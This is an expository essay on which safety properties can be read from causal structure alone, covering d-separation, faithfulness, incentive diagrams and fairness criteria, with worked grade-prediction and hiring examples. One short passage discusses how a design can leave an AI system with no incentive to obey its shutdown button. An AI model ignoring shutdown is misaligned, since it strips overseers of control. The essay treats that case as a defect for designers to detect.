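# Which safety properties can be read from structure alone, without parameters

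## What structure can and cannot settle

A safety property is a statement that some harm does not happen, such as that a private file does not leak, an applicant's race does not change a decision, or an untrusted program does not write to the disk. Engineers usually establish these properties by testing the system or calculating with its details. They can establish some properties by looking only at how the parts connect and showing that no connection allows the harm. The argument then holds whatever the details are, which is useful when the details are the weights of a large neural network or code written by a stranger.

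House plumbing is a useful analogy. If no pipe runs from the waste tank to the kitchen tap, waste cannot reach the tap through the pipes, whatever the pressure or valve settings. If a pipe does connect them, the plan of the house alone is not enough to tell whether waste will reach the tap, and someone has to check the valves.

The *structure* of a system is which of its parts can affect which others, as shown in a diagram or fixed by a design. Its *parameters* are everything the structure leaves open: probabilities, functions, trained weights, and the code of untrusted components. A *structural guarantee* holds for every setting of the parameters compatible with the structure. A *numeric guarantee* holds for particular parameters and rests on measurement, calculation or a proof about them. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019)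 makes the same distinction in different terms. There, a "graph" specifies only who interacts with whom, and a "model" is a graph plus the numbers.

### Two verdicts, and the tests that reach them

Structure alone can show either that a harm is impossible under every setting of the parameters or that it is possible under at least one. It normally cannot show that a harm is certain under every setting, because a connection permits an influence without requiring one. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the word *admits* to express possibility. A diagram admits an incentive if at least one compatible setting of the parameters produces it.

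A criterion for ruling out harms from a diagram can make two kinds of error. It can rule out a harm that some compatible parameters would produce, or fail to rule out a harm that the structure alone excludes. A *sound* criterion never makes the first error, and a *complete* criterion never makes the second. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a criterion that clears no diagram is sound and one that clears every diagram is complete, but the first is useless and the second is dangerous. A criterion that is both sound and complete classifies every diagram correctly, so no other test based on the diagram alone can improve on it.

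When a diagram fails a sound and complete test, somebody could build a harmful system with that structure. Mathematicians usually prove completeness by building such a system, choosing whatever parameters make the harm appear, and those parameters may look nothing like the ones in the system under review. A failed test is therefore a reason to measure the actual system, but it gives very little information about whether that system causes harm or how much.

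Completeness also has to be proved separately for each property. Everitt, Carey and colleagues point out that a variable can carry information about an agent's utility even when knowing the variable would not raise the utility the agent can attain. They therefore could not rely on the completeness of an older test for dependence and had to supply their own construction.

### Causal graphs and d-separation

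That older test is d-separation, which works on causal graphs. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable may directly influence another, and following the arrows never leads back to the same node. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it, and its descendants are the nodes that can be reached from it by following arrows. The graph does not specify how strongly, or by what function, each node depends on its parents.

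Geiger and Pearl (1990), in *On the Logic of Causal Models*, use an example about a wet pavement. With one extra node, for umbrellas, it covers everything needed here:

```
umbrellas <-- rain --> wet pavement <-- broken pipe
                            |
                            v
                         a slip
```

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it. The notation do(X = x) means replacing the mechanism for X with the constant x and leaving every other mechanism unchanged. Hosing down the pavement is an intervention on "wet pavement". It makes a slip more likely but has no effect on the rain, although *finding* the pavement wet would be good evidence of rain. Setting X can change Y only if the graph has a path from X to Y that follows the direction of the arrows. In this graph, handing out umbrellas on a dry day therefore causes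 no slips, whatever the parameters are.

Information travels more freely than influence, since it can also run backwards along arrows. Umbrellas in the street do predict slips. To decide when one variable can carry information about another, d-separation looks at each path between them, ignoring the direction of travel, and at the three patterns a path can contain:

- A chain, such as rain → wet pavement → slip. Rain is informative about slipping until somebody learns the state of the pavement, after which news of rain adds nothing. Knowing the middle node closes the path.
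- A fork, such as umbrellas ← rain → wet pavement. The two outer nodes share a cause and so go together. Knowing the middle node closes this path as well.
- A collider, such as rain → wet pavement ← broken pipe. Here everything is reversed. Rain and burst pipes have nothing to do with each other until somebody learns that the pavement is wet, or that someone slipped on it. From then on evidence for one cause counts against the other, because either would explain the water.

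A set Z of known variables *d-separates* X from Y if every path between them is closed. A path is closed if it contains a chain or fork whose middle node is in Z, or a collider where neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in Z. When nothing is known, umbrellas and the broken pipe are d-separated, because their only path has a collider at the pavement. If we learn that someone slipped, that path opens. If we then learn that it rained, the path closes again, this time at the fork.

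Verma and Pearl (1988) proved in *Causal Networks* that d-separation is a sound test for conditional independence. If Z d-separates X from Y, then X and Y are independent given Z, that is, P(X | Y, Z) = P(X | Z), in every probability distribution compatible with the graph. A joint distribution is compatible if it is the product of each node's probability given its parents. Geiger and Pearl proved that the test is also complete. If Z does not d-separate X from Y, there is at least one compatible distribution in which X and Y are dependent given Z, and the proof constructs it. So no other graphical test can find more independencies than d-separation does. Geiger and Pearl also showed that a single distribution can have exactly the independencies of the graph.

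The results so far concern probabilities, but *Causality and Semantic Separation* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines separation without them. It treats each node as a function of its parents and an unobserved error term, and defines separation by how changes in value can propagate through those functions. The definition is modelled on noninterference, the security property that changing secret inputs makes no difference to what an observer sees. The paper proves that this condition is equivalent to d-separation, and the proof was machine-checked in the proof assistant Rocq. The graph test therefore has a meaning for deterministic programs too.

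### When paths cancel

Three nodes are enough for the numbers to hide a path. Let X affect Y directly with strength a, and also through an intermediate variable M, with strength b from X to M and strength c from M to Y:

M = bX + noise

Y = aX + cM + noise

Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = (a + bc)X + noise. An intervention that raises X by one unit therefore changes Y by a + bc, which is the total effect.

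Without the arrows from X to Y and from M to Y, no path runs from X to Y, so the effect is zero whatever b is. With both arrows in place, the effect is zero only when a = −bc. A standard illustration, which *When Dependence Disappears* takes from Hesslow, has birth-control pills as X, pregnancy as M and thrombosis as Y. The pill raises the risk of thrombosis directly (a), but it also prevents pregnancies (b), which themselves raise that risk (c). If a = 0.3, b = −0.5 and c = 0.6, the two routes cancel exactly, and a study of pills and thrombosis would find no association. Among women whose pregnancy status stays the same, the pill would still raise the risk by 0.3.

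The settings with a, b and c between −1 and 1 form a cube. Those with a = −bc, where the effect is zero, form a curved surface inside it. This surface has no volume, or *measure zero*, so a setting picked at random from the cube has probability zero of landing on it. A property is *generic* if it holds for all parameters outside a set of measure zero. When a path exists, a nonzero effect is generic. This is a stronger claim than that the effect is nonzero for some setting, but weaker than that it is nonzero for every setting.

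Meek (1995), in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*, proved the general version for discrete variables and gave a uniform proof that also covers the Gaussian case, which others had already settled. An independence the graph does not force can hold only where some polynomial in the parameters, such as a + bc, equals zero. The solutions of such an equation have measure zero unless the polynomial is zero everywhere, and a finite graph has finitely many of these equations. A distribution is *faithful* to its graph if its only independencies are those the graph forces, so none come from exact cancellation. Almost all distributions are therefore faithful.

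The practical concern is near-cancellation rather than exact cancellation, because no experiment measures an effect with infinite precision. If a, b and c are drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, the total effect a + bc is smaller than 0.1 in absolute value about one time in ten, because whatever the value of bc, a has to fall in a window 0.2 wide out of a range 2 wide. Many of those draws have a weak direct arrow. But if a is restricted to absolute values of at least 0.5, the effect is still below 0.1 in about 3% of draws, all of them near-cancellations. Meek had already remarked that near violations of faithfulness are the interesting problem for anyone working from data.

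Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, measured how common near violations are. They start from the same three-node graph, where the covariance of the first and last variables has the form a + bc, and go on to simulate larger ones. For each setting they generated 10,000 random graphs with strengths drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, and computed all the partial correlations, meaning the correlation of each pair of variables with each possible set of other variables held fixed. They then counted the graphs in which at least one correlation that the structure does not force to zero was nonetheless tiny. For sparse graphs of ten nodes, with about two neighbours each, the results were these:

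| Threshold for "tiny" | Share of graphs with at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | nearly all |
| 0.01 | about 90% |
| 0.001 | about 70% |

A ten-node graph has up to 11,520 partial correlations, and a single small one is enough to count, so the table does not give the chance that any particular effect is hidden. A partial correlation can also be small because an arrow is weak, not only because paths cancel. In a tree, only one path joins any two nodes and nothing can cancel, yet Uhler and colleagues derive a lower bound of 1 − (1 − λ)^(p−1) for p nodes and threshold λ, which is already 61% for ten nodes and a threshold of 0.1. They get cleaner evidence on cancellation from a second set of runs, in which they kept every strength at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 away from zero. The problem shrank a great deal for trees but hardly changed for graphs with many routes between the same nodes, because large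 strengths can still offset one another there.

Inferring a missing effect from a missing path doesn't require faithfulness, but inferring a missing path from a missing effect does. An auditor who measures no effect and then removes the arrow from the graph has therefore assumed faithfulness. The assumption can also go unnoticed when the graph was learned from data, since methods that infer arrows from independencies usually presuppose it. A structural guarantee read from such a graph is no more reliable than the statistical inference that produced the graph.

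### Systems that hold a quantity steady

The measure-zero argument also depends on the assumption that parameters are drawn as if at random. Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, points out that the rational numbers have measure zero among the reals yet turn up constantly, because people don't pick numbers at random. Her biological example is the estuary sea slug. Salinity affects its cells in several ways, and its regulating mechanisms, including two ion pumps in the muscle cells, keep internal conditions constant over a wide range of external ones. Slugs whose mechanisms balanced badly tended not to leave offspring, so selection pushed the parameters towards the measure-zero set where the effects cancel.

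Engineers do the same on purpose when they design a thermostat to keep indoor temperature independent of the weather. In *When causation does not imply correlation*, Kennaway (2015) simulated a simple controller of this kind, whose output keeps adjusting until it offsets an outside disturbance. The disturbance and the output both act directly on the controlled quantity, yet their correlations with it were 0.043 and 0.002, which he treats as indistinguishable from zero. The disturbance and the output had a correlation of −0.999 with each other, although no direct arrow joins them. Someone who inferred direct causes from these correlations would miss both of the real links to the controlled quantity and add a false one between the disturbance and the output.

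"Cancellation" is a slightly loose word here. A controller contains a feedback loop, so the theorems above, which cover loop-free graphs, do not cover its diagram. Kennaway's pattern also does not require tuning two fixed strengths against each other, and it persists when the parameters change. For this reason, Weinberger (2023) argues in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference* that self-regulating systems violate faithfulness in a different way from cancelling paths, that the usual defences do not carry over, and that such cases should be widespread. Blom (2021), in *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, describes a related pattern in which a variable responds briefly to a lasting change and then returns to its old value, so a measurement taken at equilibrium would miss the response.

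Deliberate tuning can also produce the cancellation in the plain three-node case. Anyone who adjusts a system until a measured disparity reads zero is searching for parameter values that satisfy a = −bc, and may find them with both paths still in place. If b or c later shifts, for example because the system has a new population of users, the effect returns.

### Three questions to put to a structural claim

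1. *What stays fixed?* This is the structure: the arrows in a causal graph, the permissions that a kernel enforces, the layout of a network's layers. The missing connections matter most, since each of them is a claim that some influence does not exist.

2. *What stays open?* A guarantee covers every setting of whatever the structure leaves unspecified, so the wider this is, the more the guarantee is worth. It is also where any harm that the structure admits has to be measured. As Everitt, Carey and colleagues say of their own criteria, a diagram offers no help in comparing how strong two incentives are.

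3. *Which assumption ties the diagram to the real system?* The theorems hold for any system that matches the drawing, and someone has to supply a reason to think that this one does. Everitt and colleagues list the need to know the causal relationships among the limits of their method, and add that for an artificial agent many of the arrows follow from its designers' own choices. In the house, the assumption is that nobody has added a pipe since the plumber drew the plan.

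## A grade predictor: ruling out dependence on race or gender

A university uses a model to predict applicants' university grades and uses the predictions to decide whom to admit. It wants the predictions to be accurate and not to depend on race or gender. Everitt and colleagues work through this example in *Agent Incentives*. In their imaginary cohort, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and education affects the university grade. Gender affects none of these. The model receives each applicant's high school and gender as inputs, but not race.

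```
race --> high school --> education --> grade -----+
              |                                   |
              v                                   v
gender --> [predicted grade] ---------------> <accuracy>
```

For a model trained to be as accurate as possible, the diagram gives more reason for concern about race than about gender, even though the model receives gender and not race.

### The diagram and the models that fill it in

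The drawing is a *causal influence diagram*, a causal graph in which some nodes are an agent's decisions and others are the utility it maximises. Square brackets mark the decision, and angle brackets mark the utility, which here is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. An arrow from a variable into a decision is an *information link*, meaning the agent has that variable's value when it decides. All other arrows have their usual causal meaning.

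A *structural causal influence model* adds the numbers that the diagram leaves out. It gives every node except the decision a function that computes the node's value from its parents and its own random term. The random terms are independent, so a hidden factor that affected both the school and the grade would need its own node in the diagram. The decision node has no function until the agent picks a *policy*, a rule that turns the observed values into a decision, possibly with some randomness. Once the policy is in place, the result is an ordinary causal model, and interventions work as before. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected utility.

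Decision analysts originally drew influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. Everitt and colleagues instead use them to predict what a system will do if training makes it good at its objective.

### Inputs that an optimal predictor can ignore

Some inputs cannot help the model, whatever the numbers are. An observation X of a decision D is *nonrequisite* if d-separation cuts it off from every utility node downstream of D, given D itself and all the other observations:

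X ⊥ U | (observations of D, and D, without X)

Otherwise it is *requisite*. For gender, the known variables are the high school and the predicted grade. Two paths lead from gender to accuracy. The direct path runs through the predicted grade, which is known, so it is closed. The other runs from gender to the predicted grade, back up to the high school, and on through education and the actual grade. The predicted grade is a collider on this path, so knowing it opens the path there, but the high school is a fork, so knowing it closes the path. Gender is therefore nonrequisite. For the high school, the known variables are gender and the predicted grade. One path runs through the predicted grade and is closed. The other runs through education and the actual grade, neither of which is known when the prediction is made, so it is open and the high school is requisite.

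Everitt and colleagues point out that an earlier published criterion, taken literally, kept X itself among the known variables. That closes every path that starts at X, so the criterion would have wrongly ruled out dependence on the high school, which can help to predict grades.

The numeric counterpart is a variable's *value of information*, which is the highest expected utility the agent can attain when it observes the variable minus the highest it can attain when it does not. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, illustrates it with a player who earns 1 for calling a fair coin correctly. Seeing the coin first raises the player's expected earnings from 0.5 to 1, so the coin's value of information is 0.5. The graph test also applies to variables the agent does not observe, as long as they are not downstream of the decision. In that case, the test adds the missing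 information link and checks whether the new observation is requisite. Everitt and colleagues proved that this test is sound and complete for a single decision.

When the test is applied to race, with the link from race to the prediction added, every path from race to accuracy is closed at either the prediction or the high school, since both are known. Race therefore has no value of information. This shows only that giving the model an applicant's race as well as the school would not improve its accuracy. Finding out whether the predictions depend on race through the school takes a different test.

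### Response incentives

A policy *responds* to a variable if some intervention on the variable would change the decision for at least one setting of the random terms. A variable has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it. The variable can be an input or something further upstream, such as race.

To test for this on the diagram, first delete the information links from all nonrequisite observations. The result is the *minimal reduction*. Here the link from gender disappears and the link from the high school stays:

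```
race --> high school --> education --> grade -----+
              |                                   |
              v                                   v
gender     [predicted grade] ---------------> <accuracy>
```

The diagram admits a response incentive on a variable if and only if the minimal reduction has a directed path from that variable to the decision. Race has such a path, through the high school, but gender no longer does.

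The test is based on two requirements: the variable must be able to influence the decision, and the agent must have a reason to let it. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) illustrates them with a lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online and cares about the students' test results. It would be useful to know whether students will fall ill, but the lecturer cannot know this in advance. The lecturer does know the reviews of their latest paper, but these don't help with the decision. The number of graduate students in the class is both available and relevant, so it is the only one of the three variables with a response incentive.

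The soundness proof shows how to remove useless inputs from any optimal policy. If an optimal policy treats men and women from the same school differently, we can replace it with one that treats everyone from that school the way the old policy treated the men. Once the school and the prediction are fixed, gender carries no information about whether the prediction is correct, so whatever was best for the men is equally good for the women. The new policy is therefore just as accurate and ignores gender, so not every optimal policy responds to gender.

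By definition, the policy can ignore a nonrequisite input if the other inputs remain available. This alone does not show that it can ignore several at once. For example, a model given two perfect copies of the same fact can do without either one but not both. With d-separation, if the condition holds for each of two observations given the other, it also holds for both together, which is called the intersection property. (If the two observations are copies of a fact the model cannot otherwise obtain, the condition holds for neither.) The policy can therefore drop all the nonrequisite inputs at once.

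Proving completeness requires finding parameters that produce the incentive, which is easy in the grade diagram. Suppose race is +1 or −1 with equal probability, high school takes the value of race, education takes the value of high school, and grade takes the value of education. The only policy that is always right predicts the grade that matches the high school, so an intervention on race changes the high school and therefore the prediction.

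In other diagrams, the useful observation connects to the utility only through colliders. Copying no longer works there, so the general proof splits the information across observations. Suppose the agent's decision must match a hidden random sign S₁. One observation shows an independent random sign S₀, and another shows the product S₀S₁. Neither observation alone gives any information about S₁, but multiplying them gives S₀ · S₀S₁ = S₁. Without the first observation, the agent can only guess, so every optimal policy must respond to it. Longer chains of colliders work the same way, with one more factor for each additional collider.

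No real school system resembles the copying model, and whether a realistic predictor has the incentive depends on the numbers.

### One diagram, two pass rates

Suppose applicants belong to two equally large groups, A and B, and that 80% of group A and 20% of group B attend the better of two high schools. Students from the better school pass at university with probability 0.8, and students from the other school pass with probability q. The model predicts "pass" or "fail".

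If q is 0.6, the best prediction for students of either school is "pass", because most of them pass. If q is 0.4, the best prediction for students from the other school is "fail".

| | q = 0.6 | q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule with the school as an input | always "pass" | "pass" only for the better school |
| Its accuracy | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Best accuracy without the school | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Value of information of the school | 0 | 0.1 |
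| Share who actually pass, groups A and B | 76% and 64% | 72% and 48% |
| Share predicted to pass, groups A and B | 100% and 100% | 80% and 20% |
| Response incentive on race | no | yes |

Both columns have the same diagram and the same best attainable accuracy, but only the second has a response incentive on race. In that column, the optimal predictor also exaggerates the difference between the groups. Their real pass rates differ by 24 percentage points, but their predicted pass rates differ by 60, because the predictor rounds a 40% chance of passing down to "fail". In the first column, rounding removes a real difference of 12 points from the predictions.

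The incentive is also absent over a whole range of q, because the school's value of information is zero for every q from 0.5 to 0.8. Below 0.5, the value is 0.5 − q until q reaches 0.2, and it stays at 0.3 for smaller q. Meek showed that when a path exists, the effect is nonzero for almost all parameter values, and here the school and the grade are dependent for every q except 0.8. The value of information can stay at zero while that dependence changes because it is a difference between two maxima, unlike the polynomials in Meek's proof. So a diagram that admits a response incentive gives weaker grounds for expecting one than a path gives for expecting an effect.

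### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed that a decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. Write A for the sensitive attribute, X for the person's other observed features and Ŷ for the prediction. The predictor is *counterfactually fair* if, for every outcome y, every x and a, and every alternative value a′,

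P(Ŷ under do(A = a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ under do(A = a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Both sides condition on the same facts about the same person. Only the intervention differs.

Suppose each student has a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and attends the better school if it is below 0.8 for group A or below 0.2 for group B. Consider a student from group A at the better school, with q at 0.4, so that the model predicts "pass". The first step is to infer what we can about the student's random terms from these facts, which here means that the number is below 0.8. The second step changes the group to B and keeps the number fixed. The third recomputes everything downstream. The student would still attend the better school only if the number is below 0.2, which has probability 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 given that it is below 0.8. The probability of a "pass" prediction falls from 1 to 0.25, so the predictor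 is unfair.

The answer of 0.25 depends on more than the attendance rates. If a student's chances under the two groups came from two unrelated random numbers, the rates would be the same but the answer would be 0.2, so the definition needs functions with random terms and not just probabilities. Here the verdict is "unfair" on either assumption.

Kusner and colleagues also showed that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function only of variables that are not descendants of the attribute, a condition that can be read from the graph. Intervening on the attribute cannot change these variables, so it cannot change anything computed from them. This structural guarantee holds for every function the predictor might compute from them, optimal or not.

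The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and their example of a car insurer shows what lies outside it. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one race prefer red cars too, but are neither more aggressive nor more accident-prone. An insurer that prices by colour alone overcharges that race, although it never uses race as an input. In a linear model, adding race as an input removes the unfairness. If the preference for red is race + aggression and the accident rate equals aggression, a regression on both inputs learns to predict

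preference for red − race = aggression

and changing a driver's race leaves the price unchanged. Here both inputs carry the influence of race, and the two influences cancel. The fairness is numeric, with the weakness of every cancellation. In a city where race affected colour preference one and a half times as strongly, the same formula would give aggression + 0.5 × race, and the overcharge would be back.

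Researchers disagree about how much the counterfactual definition adds to simpler ones. *Demographic parity* requires only that the predictions have the same distribution in every group. Rosenblatt and a co-author argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) that every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial modification turns any algorithm with demographic parity into a counterfactually fair one. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes the equivalence.

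Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute exactly when the attribute has a response incentive. One direction follows because a policy that never responds to the attribute is fair. The other is harder because a policy that randomises can be fair on average and still respond to the attribute in particular cases, for instance by flipping the outcome of a coin toss. The proof puts the possible decisions in a fixed order and replaces such a policy with one that always takes the first decision the original might have made in each situation. The new policy is still optimal, since every decision the original might have made was optimal, and it no longer responds to the attribute.

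So when q is 0.4, better training does not help, because more data and a better optimiser bring the model closer to the rule that passes 80% of one group and 20% of the other. The university has to change the structure, and Everitt and colleagues suggest no longer giving the model the high school. Race then has no path to the prediction, so every policy is fair with respect to race, including badly trained ones. In the worked example, this change lowers the best accuracy from 0.7 to 0.6 if q is 0.4 and does not change it if q is 0.6, so the loss of accuracy cannot be read from the diagram alone.

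Hiding the school from the model can make race useful for predicting the grade. Race had no value of information while the school was an input. Without the school, the path from race through school and education to the grade is open, and the redesigned diagram admits positive value of information for race. When q is 0.4, a model that learned an applicant's race could raise its accuracy from 0.6 to 0.62 by predicting "pass" for all of group A and "fail" for all of group B, so its predictions would depend only on race. This could happen even if nobody deliberately supplied race, because an input such as a postcode may correlate with it. In that case the diagram was missing an arrow, and the guarantee did not apply to the real system.

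### An absent incentive does not make the trained model fair

"No response incentive" for gender means only that *some* optimal policy ignores gender. It does not guarantee that every optimal policy does, let alone a particular trained model.

Ties are the clearest case. If q is exactly 0.5 and half the students of each school are women, predictions of "pass" and "fail" are equally accurate for the other school, so a model could pass that school's men, fail its women and still be optimal, with an accuracy of 0.65. Exact ties are rare, but near-ties can also lead to a model that treats men and women differently, because training stops when a model is good, not when it is perfect. Failing the women from the other school lowers overall accuracy by 0.25 × (2q − 1), because they are a quarter of all applicants and accuracy among them falls by 2q − 1. At q = 0.51 the loss is half a percentage point,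 which a chance pattern in the training data could easily outweigh.

The university can prevent the prediction from depending on gender by deleting gender from the model's inputs. The soundness proof guarantees that this does not lower the best attainable accuracy, and with no path left from gender to the prediction, no policy can respond to it. The incentive test is therefore most useful for identifying which links the university can remove without lowering that accuracy. If the link stays, the guarantee is only that some optimal policy ignores gender, and training may not have found that policy.

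This asymmetry is a disadvantage when the designer wants the system to respond to something, because structure can show that a design fails to secure the response but not that it succeeds. Everitt and colleagues mention an AI system's shutdown button, which the system should have an incentive to obey. If the minimal reduction has no path from the button to the system's decision, some optimal policy ignores the button, so the design is provably defective. If there is a path, obedience is possible but not guaranteed.

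### Several decisions

The analysis so far covers a single decision, but an admissions office makes many. One model predicts grades, another ranks candidates for scholarships, and an officer who sees some of the output makes the offers. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives the first complete test of value of information for diagrams with more than one decision.

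It applies to *soluble* diagrams. A diagram is soluble if its decisions can be ordered so that, at each one, the agent can find its best rule without knowing which rules the earlier decisions followed. Perfect memory is enough for this, but a diagram can also be soluble when the agent forgets what no longer matters. The test repeats the earlier one. We remove nonrequisite information links one at a time, checking again after each removal because it may have made another link nonrequisite, until none is left. The order of removal does not affect the result. A link from an ordinary variable to a decision can carry positive value of information if and only if it remains after this process.

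Soundness was already known, but the completeness proof for one decision breaks down when there are two. The old construction rewards an agent for passing on what it observed. If whoever makes a later decision can observe the same thing, they can pass it on instead, and the first agent no longer needs to look. Van Merwijk and colleagues solve this with what amounts to a game for two partners. Somebody tosses a coin and puts a random bit in each of two envelopes, labelled heads and tails. The first partner chooses an envelope, and the second, who has seen the coin, opens it. The second partner then names an envelope and states which bit it contains. The pair earns one point if the stated bit is right and another if the named envelope matches the coin.

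If the first partner sees the coin, the pair always earns 2. If not, the first partner picks the wrong envelope half the time. The second partner's best response is then to name the matching envelope and guess its content, which earns 1.5 on average. This lowers the overall average to 1.75, so observing the coin is worth 0.25 to the first partner, even though the second has seen it too. For longer chains of decisions, van Merwijk and colleagues nest such games in a tree and solve them from the last decision back to the first.

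The theorem does not cover the value of remembering one's own past *decisions*, and there the graph test can fail to rule out a link that has no value. For example, an agent that will need to match an earlier choice can make the same choice every time, which leaves it nothing to remember. The theorem also covers only value of information. Van Merwijk and colleagues left response incentives with several decisions to future work, so the fairness result above has no equally complete version for a whole admissions process.

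The test is quick to run because each check only follows arrows. Calculating the value of information can be far harder. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) defines a measure of the largest gain in utility that a given improvement in information can bring. Computing this measure for perfect information is NP-complete, even for an agent that forgets nothing, so no known algorithm handles every large case efficiently.

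Many arrangements of separate models are not soluble. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) gives a small example. One agent sees a coin and makes a mark. A second agent sees only the mark and has to say whether the coin shows heads or tails. The diagram is insoluble because the second agent's best rule depends on the first agent's code, since a cross could mean either side. Seeing the mark raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 1, but none of the existing graph criteria could settle whether the mark has value, so the paper had to analyse the case by hand.

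The strongest known test for insoluble diagrams is a sound one that Lee and Bareinboim published in 2020. It clears an observation when several conditions all hold. Carey and colleagues proved that the first condition is necessary for a wide class of diagrams. If it fails for every observation, and the basic paths are present, then any observation can have positive value for some choice of parameters. They could not prove the same for the remaining conditions because agents can pass information to one another indirectly. In one of their diagrams, two other decisions each output a scrambled form of a value, and a third agent recovers the value by combining the two outputs, so it never needs to observe the value directly. The usual construction then fails to show that the observation matters, and no replacement is known that works in every diagram. A link that the test clears is therefore as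 safe in an insoluble diagram as in any other, but a link that it does not clear may still be harmless for every setting of the parameters.

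## A hiring test: one diagram, two loss functions

In the grade example, the optimal predictor exaggerated a real difference between groups with one set of numbers and erased it with another. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues study this kind of distortion in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (2022). Their main example keeps the population fixed and changes only the *loss function*, the rule that scores predictions against true outcomes during training.

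An employer trains a model to predict whether job applicants will pass a hiring test. The model receives only the applicant's degree subject, maths or statistics. Gender affects the choice of subject, and the subject affects the test result.

```
gender --> degree --> test result ----+
              |                       |
              v                       v
          [prediction] -------> <minus the loss>
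```

Among men, 80% studied maths and 20% statistics. Among women it is the other way round. Maths graduates pass with probability 0.51 and statistics graduates with probability 0.49, so the pass rates are

men: 0.8 × 0.51 + 0.2 × 0.49 = 0.506

women: 0.2 × 0.51 + 0.8 × 0.49 = 0.494

and the gap in true outcomes is 0.012.

### Squared error and zero-one loss

Suppose first the employer trains with squared error. If an applicant passes with probability p, predicting x gives an average loss of p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x², which is smallest at x = p. The optimal model therefore predicts 0.51 for maths and 0.49 for statistics. Its average prediction is 0.506 for men and 0.494 for women, so the gap is again 0.012.

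Zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so the best prediction is the more likely result, which is "pass" for every maths graduate and "fail" for every statistics graduate. The model now predicts "pass" for 80% of men and 20% of women, a gap of 0.6.

To measure what the model adds, Ashurst and colleagues define *introduced total variation*. Write A for the sensitive attribute, Y for the true outcome and Ŷ for the prediction. The total variation of a variable is the difference between its averages in the two groups, and

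introduced total variation = |total variation of Ŷ| − |total variation of Y|

It is 0 under squared error and 0.6 − 0.012 = 0.588 under zero-one loss. A negative value would mean the model shrinks the disparity. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) uses a closely related measure to study automated scoring of tests taken by English language learners.

The extra disparity gains the employer very little accuracy. If men and women apply in equal numbers, the zero-one model is right 51% of the time, while a model that predicts "pass" for everybody is right 50% of the time and has no gap.

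Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, split such gaps into a part inherited from the true outcomes and a part due to rounding, here 0.012 and 0.588. In their own example, a company had hired 51% of male and 49% of female applicants. Rounding the predicted probabilities widens this 2-point gap to 100 points, because every man is above the cutoff and every woman is below it. They argue that when the law excuses a disparity as a business necessity, regulators should say whether the excuse covers only the inherited part or also the part due to rounding.

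### Demographic parity, separation and sufficiency

Auditors often use three other criteria, all of them conditions on the joint distribution of A, Y and Ŷ:

- *Demographic parity*, Ŷ ⊥ A: equally distributed predictions in every group, as in the previous section.
- *Separation*, Ŷ ⊥ A | Y: among people with the same true outcome, the predictions have the same distribution in every group. For yes-or-no predictions this means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, a condition known as equalised odds.
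- *Sufficiency*, Y ⊥ A | Ŷ: among people with the same prediction, the true outcome has the same distribution in every group, so a given prediction means the same thing for everyone.

These are numeric criteria. A diagram can sometimes force one of them to hold, but otherwise somebody has to check the data. In the hiring test, none of the three distinguishes the two models:

| | Squared error | Zero-one loss |
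|---|---|---|
| Predictions for maths and statistics | 0.51 and 0.49 | 1 and 0 |
| Gap in predictions | 0.012 | 0.6 |
| Introduced total variation | 0 | 0.588 |
| Demographic parity | fails | fails |
| Separation | fails | fails |
| Sufficiency | holds | holds |

Separation fails by very different margins. Of the applicants who would pass the test, the zero-one model predicts a pass for 81% of the men and 21% of the women. Under squared error, the average prediction for the same people is 0.506 for the men and 0.494 for the women. Sufficiency holds in both cases because of the graph's structure. Either prediction reveals the degree, and given the degree, the result is independent of gender by d-separation.

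Ashurst and colleagues prove that separation rules out introduced disparity when the outcome is yes or no and predictions lie between 0 and 1. Under separation,

gap in predictions = gap in outcomes × (average prediction for those who pass − average prediction for those who fail)

and the bracket is at most 1 in size. The converse is false, since the squared-error model violates separation and introduces nothing. Sufficiency gives the opposite protection. With yes-or-no predictions it prevents the model from *reducing* the disparity, but it sets no useful limit on how much the model adds. Demographic parity makes the gap in predictions zero, so it also rules out introduced disparity, though the criteria often conflict with one another when the groups' outcomes differ.

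There is also an exact relation in terms of mutual information, I(X; Y), which measures how much one variable reveals about another:

I(Ŷ; A) − I(Y; A) = I(Ŷ; A | Y) − I(Y; A | Ŷ)

The right-hand side is the violation of separation minus the violation of sufficiency. In the hiring test, this difference is about 0.278 bits under both losses, because both models reveal the degree perfectly and mutual information doesn't depend on how far apart the two predictions are. An auditor who cares about the size of the gap should therefore not substitute it for introduced total variation, even though it looks like a more general version of that measure.

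### What the diagram can rule out

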